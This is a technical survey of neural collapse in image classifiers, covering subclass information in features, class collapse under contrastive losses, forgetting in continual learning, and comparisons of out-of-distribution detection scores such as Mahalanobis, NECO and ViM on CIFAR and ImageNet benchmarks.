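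To measure how much of the original classes remained, they tried to reconstruct the ten labels without using them. They first reduced the training features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Then they split the result into two clusters with a standard algorithm and trained a linear probe on the original, unreduced features to predict the cluster. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the probe identified the original class with more than 93% accuracy, whereas a classifier given only the merged label could not exceed 50%. The probe's accuracy was close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start.

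The procedure was set to find two original classes in each merged class, and the reported accuracy is for the best matching of clusters to class names. Neither advantage could raise accuracy from 50% to 93% if the features lacked information about the original classes. The clusters also came from training images, where collapse is strongest, so the result does not depend on test features being more spread out.

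The original classes still formed visible clusters after a much longer run of 1,000 epochs. They might eventually merge, but they can survive far more training than most networks receive.

Subclasses survive better when they look more different from each other. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 official superclasses of five similar classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on these superclasses mixed some of the original classes in its features, such as bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though it kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu instead merged the 100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better. The 93% on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from a favourable case, since most of the merged pairs in that dataset combine an animal with a vehicle.

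A simulation with artificial data varied the similarity between subclasses directly. It drew points from eight clusters, merged the clusters in pairs and trained a small network on the merged labels. Subclasses stood out more clearly in the features when the original clusters were further apart, or when the inputs or the hidden layer had more dimensions. The amount of weight decay made no difference in this simulation, but in the CIFAR-10 networks some combinations of learning rate and weight decay preserved more structure than others.

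They also proved that a network with one hidden layer can keep two such clusters apart when they share a label. The proof assumes that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the network's outputs are still small. It helps explain why the original classes appear early, but not why they persist long after the training error reaches zero.

Architecture also matters. A DenseNet behaved like the ResNet, but a VGG network did not separate the original classes within a merged class, even early in training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu could not explain the exception. Their evidence for it is based on average distances, which can miss faint differences, so the VGG features may still have contained information about the original classes.

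### When the loss itself rewards exact collapse

Cross-entropy depends on features only through the logits. Supervised contrastive learning compares the features with one another, so its loss responds to differences between images of a class in every direction. For an image $i$ with a feature $z_i$ of length one, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

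Here $P_i$ is the set of other images of the same class in the batch, $a$ runs over all other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature.

Suppose $z_i\cdot z_p/\tau$ has the same value $s$ for every image in $P_i$, and let $N$ be the part of the denominator that comes from other classes. The loss simplifies to $\log(|P_i| + Ne^{-s})$, which falls as $s$ rises. The largest possible $s$ is $1/\tau$, reached when the features coincide. Unequal values with the same average would raise the loss, because the exponential is convex. At the overall minimum, each class occupies a single point and these points form a simplex. In work on this loss, the merging of features is called "class collapse".

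Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Details Matter*, tested what collapse does to subclasses. They trained image transformers on coarse labels, froze their weights, and trained a linear layer on the original fine labels. The coarse labels were "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10, digits below five and the rest for MNIST, and the 20 official superclasses for CIFAR-100. Each dataset has five times as many fine classes as coarse ones, so features that contained only the coarse label would allow about 20% accuracy.

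Supervised contrastive training reached 52.5% on CIFAR-10, 62.4% on CIFAR-100 and 98.8% on MNIST. The features therefore retained much more than the label, even though the loss rewards exact collapse. But some information was lost or hard for the linear layer to extract, since self-supervised training with the same architecture reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10.

The remedy adds a second term to the loss, which pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from other images of its class. This spread loss raised the accuracy to 76.1% on CIFAR-10, 63.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.0% on MNIST. Accuracy on the original task of telling animals from vehicles also rose, from 96.5% to 98.1%. The features contained more information about backgrounds too. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, clustering the features recovered the hidden combinations of bird and background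 with an F1 score of 59.0, up from 47.2 (F1 balances misses against false alarms).

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perfectly Balanced*, a follow-up by largely the same team, that spreading the features out is not enough to keep subclasses separable. If the features of a class of cats are well spread, swapping the features of any two cats leaves the spread loss unchanged, and a sufficiently flexible network could produce either arrangement. The features could therefore be spread out with the breeds completely mixed. For a linear classifier to separate the breeds, the images of each breed also have to lie close together. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the subclass error that grows with the ratio of the spread within subclasses to the spread within the whole class.

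They use two methods to keep subclasses together. The first is to alter the training images, for instance by cropping them, which encourages similar features for images that look alike. Without these alterations, subclass accuracy fell by 35.4 points. The second is an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses each image and learns to reconstruct it. They attach its features to those of the contrastive network. These are the resulting accuracies on fine labels, in percent:

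| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, uneven subclasses | MNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive | 77.6 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 98.4 | 44.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 49.8 | 95.4 | 43.9 |
| With spread term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 98.5 | 45.8 |
| Autoencoder alone | 71.4 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 98.7 | 47.1 |
| Supervised contrastive, spread term and autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 99.0 | 49.6 |

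The full method gains 11.1 points on average over supervised contrastive training. Much of this comes from the autoencoder, which supplies information from outside the contrastive network. The gain from the spread term is a better measure of what the contrastive features can retain. It averages 7.3 points, but is 25.3 on CIFAR-10 and less than four on each of the other datasets.

Chen and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 showed a large gain because it had only two coarse classes, which makes collapse easier. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST also had two coarse classes and lost little. Digits may be easier to tell apart from faint differences.

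*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives formulas for the within-class variance at the minimum of the loss and uses them to identify training settings that keep this variance above zero. The measured variances matched the formulas on synthetic and real data.

Class collapse does not necessarily hurt every later use of a network. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which proposed the loss, compared it with cross-entropy and self-supervised training by fine-tuning on 12 natural-image datasets, and found similar performance. Because fine-tuning can change the features and relearn distinctions that a frozen network has lost, the subclass experiments are a stricter test of what the features contain.

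### Learned early and lost later

A minimum of the supervised contrastive loss determines the features of the training images, but not those of new images. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analyse a linear model whose inputs contain a class property (dog or cat), a subclass property (fluffy or not), irrelevant properties and noise. At every minimum, all training images of a class have the same feature, yet at some minima a linear probe can identify the subclass of new images almost perfectly.

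A model can give all the training images of a class identical features and still separate the subclasses of new images, because the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training images. The training set therefore leaves some directions unconstrained, and these overlap slightly with the subclass property. A model with large weights in those directions can separate the subclasses of new images without changing the features of the training images. The minimum of the training loss with the smallest weights puts no weight on those directions. If the subclass property averages zero over the data, a linear probe on that model's features does no better than chance on new images, so the subclass information is absent rather than faint, at least for linear probes.

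Xue and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with the supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. The network had learned to distinguish subclasses and then lost much of that ability. The researchers suggest that gradient descent favours simpler solutions, such as those with small weights, and that this bias removes the subclass information. This is a conjecture, because they prove collapse for the smallest-weight solution but not that gradient descent finds it.

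In one comparison of losses, supervised contrastive training gave a subclass accuracy of 26.1% on CIFAR-100, not far above the 20% expected from knowing the superclass and guessing the subclass. Fu and colleagues had measured 62.4% with the same superclasses and the same type of loss, but they used a transformer and added a cross-entropy loss. Because these results differ so much, the loss alone doesn't reliably predict how much subclass information a network retains.

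Combining the supervised loss with a self-supervised one, at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, raised the 26.1% to 41.4%. However, self-supervised training can also lose information that a later task might need. If an irrelevant property makes images easy to tell apart, the network may learn that property and learn less about the class. When Xue and colleagues added a channel of random bits to MNIST images, self-supervised features gave only 61.2% accuracy on the digits. Giving the two losses equal weight raised this to 79.4%.

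### Information the last layer cannot use

In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) measured this forgetting by the drop in the network's own accuracy and by the drop in the accuracy of a linear probe newly trained on its features. If the network's accuracy drops more than the probe's, the features still contain information that the last layer does not use.

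One experiment split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and kept 5% of the old images for further training. It also limited the features to ten dimensions, to test a case with more classes than dimensions. Averaged over the old tasks, the network's own accuracy fell by 52.3 points, while the accuracy of a probe trained on its features fell by only 26.2. When each task had its own output layer, the gap was smaller, with drops of 18.5 points for the network and 14.9 for the probe. A similar gap appeared without the narrow layer, on other datasets and in pretrained networks, whose probes lost almost no accuracy.

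The probe has an advantage because it trains on all the old images after the final task. The last layer trained on all of a task's images during that task, but on only a few stored ones afterwards. Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that collapse makes this shortage worse. The stored images collapse especially tightly, so they barely vary except in the directions that separate the class means, and many different class boundaries fit them equally well. Other images of the same classes still vary in the remaining directions, so a boundary that fits the stored images can misclassify the rest.

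To find out which information the last layer was missing, they built classifiers from the means and covariances of the features. A classifier that uses the true covariance rescales each direction by how much the features vary in it. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced this covariance with one that treats all directions alike, even when the class means were exact. As in the invented example, the classes in this trained network were separable, but only by a classifier that weighted the directions correctly.

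Their theory measures separability by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between two class means divided by the total variance of both classes. A high ratio shows that the classes are separable, but separable classes can also have a low ratio. In the invented example, the ratio is only 0.02 for two subclasses that a probe separates almost perfectly.

If the network trains on no old images, the theory predicts that what remains of an old class is orthogonal to the current class means. No gradient from the loss maintains this remainder, and weight decay shrinks it by a constant factor at each step. At the settings used for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, that factor is 0.99999. The remainder would take about 69,000 steps to halve, compared with roughly 15,600 steps of training per task. The information can therefore stay faint for a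 long time before it effectively disappears. Weight decay also helps preserve the information by limiting the growth of the current class means, which would otherwise add to the noise in the old features.

Lanzillotta and colleagues treat forgotten classes as out-of-distribution, which they define as having an average feature at right angles to the current class means. Their measurements support this comparison, since the average features of forgotten classes, and of classes the network had yet to learn, had almost no component along the current class means. But individual images may behave differently from their average. If the images of an unseen class landed on all the current class means in equal numbers, their average would also have no component along those means, but none of the images would be detected as out-of-distribution.

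## Supervised, self-supervised and pretrained models compared on natural images

On ordinary photographs, networks trained with labels are not consistently worse at detecting unfamiliar images than networks trained without labels. Labels tend to help when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, but self-supervised networks often do as well or better when the images look very different. Changing only the OOD score also reverses some published comparisons.

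Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets contain the same kind of small photograph but different classes, so researchers treat each as near OOD for the other. They usually treat SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as far OOD. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from SVHN.

### The first comparisons, 2019 to 2021

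In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify images and, as an added self-supervised task, to predict whether each image was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A network can recognise a zebra by its stripes, but it needs some knowledge of shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. They reported large gains in detecting near OOD images, although the added task had little effect on accuracy.

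Winkens and colleagues (2020) combined the classification loss with contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images.

Contrastive methods normally pull all altered copies of an image together, but *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) pushes rotated copies away from the original, on the idea that a rotated photograph is a mild example of an OOD input. Its basic score multiplies a new image's cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the new image's feature vector, because familiar images tend to have longer ones.

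Tack and colleagues tested CSI with one class as familiar and the rest of the dataset as OOD. CSI raised the best average AUROC from 90.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. These tests cannot show whether labels harm detection, because with only one familiar class there is nothing to classify.

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, put the question about labels directly. They trained one ResNet-50 with labels and another by contrastive training without them, for 500 epochs each, and scored both with the Mahalanobis distance. For the network trained without labels, they measured the distance to the mean of all training features, so that labels played no part in detection either. These are the AUROC figures that they report for their own networks and for the earlier methods, in percent:

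| Training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, MSP score | 89.8 | 95.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Labels, Mahalanobis score | 90.6 | 99.6 | 55.3 | 94.5 |
| Labels and rotation task | 90.9 | 98.9 | – | – |
| Labels and contrastive task (Winkens) | 92.9 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 95.6 |
| No labels, CSI | 89.2 | 99.8 | – | – |
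| No labels, SSD | 90.6 | 99.6 | 69.6 | 94.9 |
| Supervised contrastive, SSD+ | 93.4 | 99.9 | 78.3 | 98.2 |

The rows come from several papers that used different networks (the network from Winkens and colleagues was four times as wide), so differences of a point or two mean little.

When both were scored with the Mahalanobis distance, the networks trained with and without labels tied on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the network trained without labels reached 69.6% and the supervised one 55.3%. But the maximum softmax probability of a supervised classifier reached 78.0% on the same pair, so training with labels had not removed the information that separates the two datasets, and the Mahalanobis distance was just bad at detecting it. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum softmax probability for supervised networks by more than 15 points.

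The network trained without labels did better on 15 of the 23 pairs in the paper's table, worse on five and equally well on three. The paper's text refers to 16 pairs. The network's worst result was on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. It scored 45.2%, which is below chance, while the network trained with labels scored 75.5%.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that the directions in which the training features varied most did the least to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. A plain distance depends mainly on those directions, which explains why dividing by the training features' spread in each direction helped here.

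Their last method, SSD+, uses labels again, through the supervised contrastive loss. This raised the result on both near pairs. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score rose to 72.1%, and a small classifier trained on the same features reached the 78.3% in the table.

### Why telling images apart preserves more than the labels require

The self-supervised contrastive loss has the same form as the supervised one, except that an image has only one partner, the other altered copy of itself. If $z_i$ is the feature of one copy and $z_{i'}$ that of its partner, both of length one, the loss is

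$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_{i'}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Take a batch of two cats and two dogs, with two copies of each and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, and suppose that the copies of any one image have identical features. In a collapsed arrangement, both cats are at one point and both dogs at the opposite point. In a spread arrangement, the four animals are at the corners of a tetrahedron, so the cosine between any two is $-1/3$. The losses are:

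| Arrangement | Supervised contrastive loss | Self-supervised contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Spread | 2.13 | 0.35 |

Merging the features of the two cat images lowers the supervised loss but raises the self-supervised loss. When the features have collapsed, a copy of the first image is exactly as close to the second image as to the other copy of the first, so the self-supervised loss cannot get near zero.

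To separate the cats from one another, the network has to respond to properties that differ between them, such as breed, pose or background. A cross-entropy classifier can discard these properties once it separates cats from dogs.

Contrastive training also discards some information, however. It trains the network to give both altered copies of an image the same feature, which discourages it from encoding anything the alterations change. If they distort colours, for example, the network can't rely on exact colour to match the copies. The choice of alterations therefore has an unusually large effect on what the features contain, and CSI uses this to make the network encode orientation.

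A property that all the training images share does not help tell them apart either, so the contrastive loss does not directly reward encoding domain features. The argument for self-supervised training is therefore stronger for varied photographs than for images from a single visual context.

Self-supervised features still group images largely by class, because images of the same class tend to look alike in many ways. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, list five self-supervised ResNet-50s whose frozen features let a linear classifier reach 71% to 75% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes.

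An experiment with CIFAR-10.1 gives evidence that supervised features contain more than the class. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new test images collected to match CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes, so any difference between the two sets must lie in something other than the class. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) drew a group of images from each set and tested whether their features differed by more than chance. With 200 images per group, the test found a difference in 70% of trials using a contrastive ResNet-50 and in 31% using a supervised one. With 1,000 images per group, it found a difference every time with both networks. The supervised features therefore also contained the difference, but more weakly.

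The advantage did not extend reliably to new classes. On groups of three images, their better test gave the contrastive network an AUROC of 65.3% on ImageNet-O, against 62.6% for the supervised one. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, the supervised network scored higher, at 98.0% against 95.4%.

### Near and far

A property that distinguishes individual images need not distinguish familiar classes from new ones. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 in three ways for 300 epochs: with cross-entropy, with the supervised contrastive loss and with a self-supervised contrastive method called MoCo. They did not fine-tune the MoCo network on labels. With a Mahalanobis score that used a separate covariance for each class, the AUROC was, in percent:

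| Pair | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against MNIST | 93.1 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 89.1 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 against MNIST | 65.6 | 62.5 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 85.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 61.4 |

Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training without fine-tuning is competitive for far OOD but poor for near OOD. The near-OOD conclusion holds for both pairs, but the far-OOD conclusion is less secure. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the self-supervised network gave MNIST digits higher familiarity scores than CIFAR-100 photographs, although the digits are very different from the photographs.

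Its results also relied on labels, because the score needs the class of every training image to compute the means and covariances. With a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the training features surround a new one and needs no labels, the self-supervised result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 90.8% to 57.4%, while the cross-entropy network's rose from 89.1% to 95.0%.

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Sehwag and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.6% without labels, 12 points higher than Keshtmand and colleagues. Differences in training probably account for part of this gap. Sehwag and colleagues trained for longer, with batches twice as large, and found that both choices mattered a great deal for this pair of datasets. They also used a temperature of 0.5, while Keshtmand and colleagues used 0.07. In a separate test by Sehwag and colleagues on a ResNet-18, lowering the temperature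 from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced AUROC from 89.5% to 85.5%, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced AUROC to 71.6%. The near-OOD weakness therefore depends partly on how well the contrastive training went.

The frozen DINOv2 in the tissue example followed a similar pattern, with no errors on digits and many on unseen tissue.

### Large pretrained models

The largest early improvement on near OOD came from pretraining on labelled data and then fine-tuning on labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started from vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The models had already learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and scored images with the Mahalanobis distance. The best model reached an AUROC of 96.2% against CIFAR-10, up from a previous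 record of about 85%. The researchers also tried an easier version of the task themselves, in which they had to remember only CIFAR-10's ten classes, and estimated human performance at 96%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training with labels leaves a network unable to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But the pretraining had probably taught the network about the classes that the test counted as unfamiliar. ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 categories, which almost certainly include aeroplanes, frogs and trucks.

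To find out how much the labels contributed, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2 with the same transformer architecture. They stopped fine-tuning the supervised model early so that both had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 89%. The supervised model reached an AUROC of 93.1% and DINO 88.8%. They attribute the gap to the labels used in pretraining and describe both models as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. But DINO's public models were generally pretrained on the smaller, thousand-class ImageNet, so the amount of data may also differ.

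Xiao and colleagues found the opposite. They froze two ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and one with SimCLRv2, a contrastive method. They applied the same Mahalanobis detector to both, which grouped the familiar images into clusters without using their labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the self-supervised network scored 98.3% on SVHN, compared with 86.3% for the supervised network, and 81.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.4%. It also scored higher on all 24 pairs of datasets with larger images. On a pair made up of dog breeds and pets, for instance, it scored 94.5% and the supervised network scored 72.4%.

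Xiao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a classifier mainly keeps information relevant to its own thousand labels, which may not help with other datasets. That fits the theory of neural collapse. However, they used publicly available models, whose training schedules and image augmentations may have differed.

Two differences could reconcile these results. Fort and colleagues used transformers instead of a ResNet, and they fine-tuned every model on the familiar classes instead of freezing it. Fine-tuning looks like the more important difference. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained with labels, and it reached 95.5% against CIFAR-100, compared with 70.4% for the frozen supervised ResNet-50 of Xiao and colleagues. But Fort's ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and Xiao's on the smaller ImageNet, so the pretraining data may also explain some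 of the gap.

### Different networks suit different scores

These comparisons each use one or two scores chosen in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on two main kinds of network, VGG-13s trained from scratch and ViTs fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They trained on four datasets, repeated every configuration five times and looked for the group of scores that were statistically tied with the best. They excluded familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that a score got no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes.

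They also measured collapse. Their within-class figure is the original NC1 metric divided once more by the number of classes. The values below undo that division, so they are comparable with NC1 as defined earlier:

| Training set | NC1, VGG-13 | NC1, ViT | NC3, VGG-13 | NC3, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
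| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.42 | 7.44 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The NC3 metric equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two long vectors, one made by joining all the weight vectors and the other by joining all the class means. It is 0 when the two are perfectly aligned and 2 when they are orthogonal. The cosine was between 0.94 and 0.98 for the VGG-13s, but only between 0.37 and 0.57 for the ViTs. On CIFAR-10, the ViTs' classes were nearly as tight as those of the VGG-13s, but their weight vectors were much less aligned with the class means. This resembles the partial collapse that AdamW produced.

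For the VGG-13s, energy and the largest logit were the most reliable scores on near-OOD data. On more distant OOD data, the most reliable scores were those based on the geometry of the classes, such as the cosine between a feature and the closest class weight vector. In a collapsed network, this cosine is almost 1 for familiar images, so even a small deviation is easy to detect.

For the ViTs, the best scores at every distance included another kind, which measures how much of a feature lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. Frozen DINOv2 and CLIP (a model trained on images and their captions) were also far from collapse, with NC3 between 0.61 and 1.29. With DINOv2, a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one was among the best scores for far OOD on three of the four datasets.

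Networks with similar collapse metrics tended to have similar rankings of OOD detection scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this to choose scores for a new network without any OOD images. A predictor fitted to the VGG-13s picked good shortlists for ResNet-18s, but a random shortlist of the same size did better on the ViTs, so the relationship between collapse and the best score did not carry over from convolutional networks to ViTs.

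The study ranks scores within each kind of network, so it doesn't show which kind detects better. But it casts doubt on comparisons that apply a single score to every network, because a logit-based score may favour a classifier trained from scratch and miss much of what a pretrained model's features contain.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The effect of labels is the best studied of the possible causes. Four comparisons change the labels while keeping the architecture and the score the same:

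| Study | Also held fixed | Better on near OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Training images, epochs | Tie on CIFAR-10, no labels on CIFAR-100 |
| Keshtmand and colleagues | Training images, epochs | Labels |
| Xiao and colleagues | Pretraining images, frozen weights | No labels |
| Fort and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, accuracy after fine-tuning | Labels |

Since the results split evenly, labels alone cannot explain how well a network detects near-OOD images. Changing the labels also means changing the loss, and usually the image augmentations used with it.

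More data helps even when the objective stays the same. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images but many more unlabelled ones. When Sehwag and colleagues added 10,000 of the unlabelled images, their AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 94.7% to 99.4%. More varied data does not always help. The frozen contrastive network of Xiao and colleagues was pretrained on all of ImageNet, yet on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it scored nine points lower than the network Sehwag and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

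Fort and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture better than most studies by comparing models all pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels. A large ResNet and a ViT reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the ResNet's AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 90.1% and the ViT's 95.5%. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, reached 95.3%. Size also matters, as a smaller ResNet reached only 81.7%. *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023) also found that pretrained transformers detected better than pretrained ResNets, but could not determine whether the cause was the architecture, the pretraining or the number of parameters.

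The way training images are altered can matter as much as the training objective. In single-class tests on CIFAR-10 that Xiao and colleagues cite, treating strongly altered copies as different images raised the AUROC of contrastive training from 89.0% to 92.5%. The way test images are resized also affects results. Xiao and colleagues had to enlarge CIFAR images to fit a network trained on ImageNet. Switching from the crudest enlargement method to a smoother one raised their AUROC on single-class CIFAR-100 from 80.7% to 92.6%, a larger gain than most of those attributed to self-supervised training.

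Krumpl and colleagues (2026), whom Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No score was best for all the models. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate. Fort and colleagues illustrate it with a plot of sunflowers and turtles from CIFAR-100 and automobiles from CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained ViT already separated the three groups, but the automobiles were not clearly outliers by Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 labels, the sunflowers and turtles formed tighter clusters and the automobiles had high distances, so in this case training on labels made the unfamiliar class easier to detect.

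## Does stronger collapse help detection? Tests on natural images

If tighter clusters made the automobiles easier to detect for Fort and colleagues, stronger neural collapse should improve detection in general. Several detectors that use the geometry of collapsed features perform well, and within a single network, the more collapsed layers tend to detect unfamiliar images better. But networks with almost the same degree of collapse can differ greatly in detection, so collapse alone does not explain these results.

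### Where unfamiliar images land

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measured where unfamiliar images land relative to the class means as training proceeds. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on the same images. At intervals they computed the mean feature $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ of an unfamiliar dataset, either CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and its average cosine with the class means, ignoring signs:

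$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \left|\frac{\mu_c\cdot\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert}\right|$$

This measure is zero when the OOD mean is at right angles to every class mean. It fell towards zero in both networks and ended much lower in the ViT. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose this tendency as a fifth property of neural collapse, which they call NC5, or ID/OOD orthogonality. When they fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet, the measure started at 0.2 or less for every OOD dataset and fell only slightly, so most of the separation in that ViT came from pretraining.

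The measure describes an average, so individual images may still lie close to the class means, as with the forgotten classes in continual learning. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this and, as further evidence, plot the ViT's features along the two directions in which the CIFAR-10 features vary most. The familiar classes form separate clusters, and the unfamiliar images gather around the origin. However, ten class means can differ in nine directions, so an image near the origin in these two may be far from it in the other seven.

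### NECO, ViM and NCI

The NECO score measures how much of a feature lies in the main directions of the training data. Principal component analysis finds the $d$ directions in which the training features vary most. If $P$ projects a feature onto these directions, the score is

$$\text{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

A feature that lies entirely in the main directions scores 1, and a feature at right angles to all of them scores 0. In a fully collapsed network, the main directions are the ones that separate the class means, so familiar images should score close to 1.

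ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the residual, the component of the feature outside the main directions, which NECO leaves out. It rescales the residual's length to match the typical size of the largest logit on the training data, then treats the result as the logit of an extra, imaginary class. A large value for this class marks the image as unfamiliar.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2025) introduces NCI, which combines a feature's length with its closeness to the class weight vectors. In a collapsed network, these vectors align with the class means.

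An invented example shows how these quantities differ. Three classes have means $(2, 0, 0)$, $(-1, 1.73, 0)$ and $(-1, -1.73, 0)$, which form a simplex in the first two coordinates. The third coordinate is the residual.

| Input | Feature | NECO | Residual length | Cosine with closest class mean | Feature length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | (1.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
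| Unfamiliar, at right angles | (0.3, 0, 2) | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Unfamiliar, between two classes | (−2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Unfamiliar, short | (0.3, 0, 0.02) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar, on a class mean | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

NECO and the residual both detect the image whose feature vector is at right angles to the class means. They miss the image whose vector lies between two classes, which only the cosine detects, and the one whose vector is short, which only the length detects. None of these measures can detect the image whose vector lies on a class mean.

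Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the OOD mean scores exactly zero if collapse is complete and the OOD mean is perpendicular to all the class means. Their proof uses a lemma that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after projection onto the main directions. This is false in general, since $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular but both project to $(1, 0)$ on the first axis. The theorem still holds without the lemma if $d$ counts only directions in which the class means differ. Those directions are combinations of the class means, so a vector perpendicular to all the class means has no component along them.

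### How well NECO works

For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the NECO ratio by the network's largest logit. They tested the result with ImageNet as the familiar set and five unfamiliar datasets: ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist and two collections of scenes. These are average values of FPR@95 in percent, for three transformers (ViT, SwinV2 and DeiT) and a ResNet-50:

| Score | ViT | SwinV2 | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
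|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit alone | 33.1 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| NECO ratio alone | 33.8 | 62.4 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| NECO ratio times largest logit | 27.5 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| Residual alone | 37.7 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| ViM | 29.5 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 76.6 |

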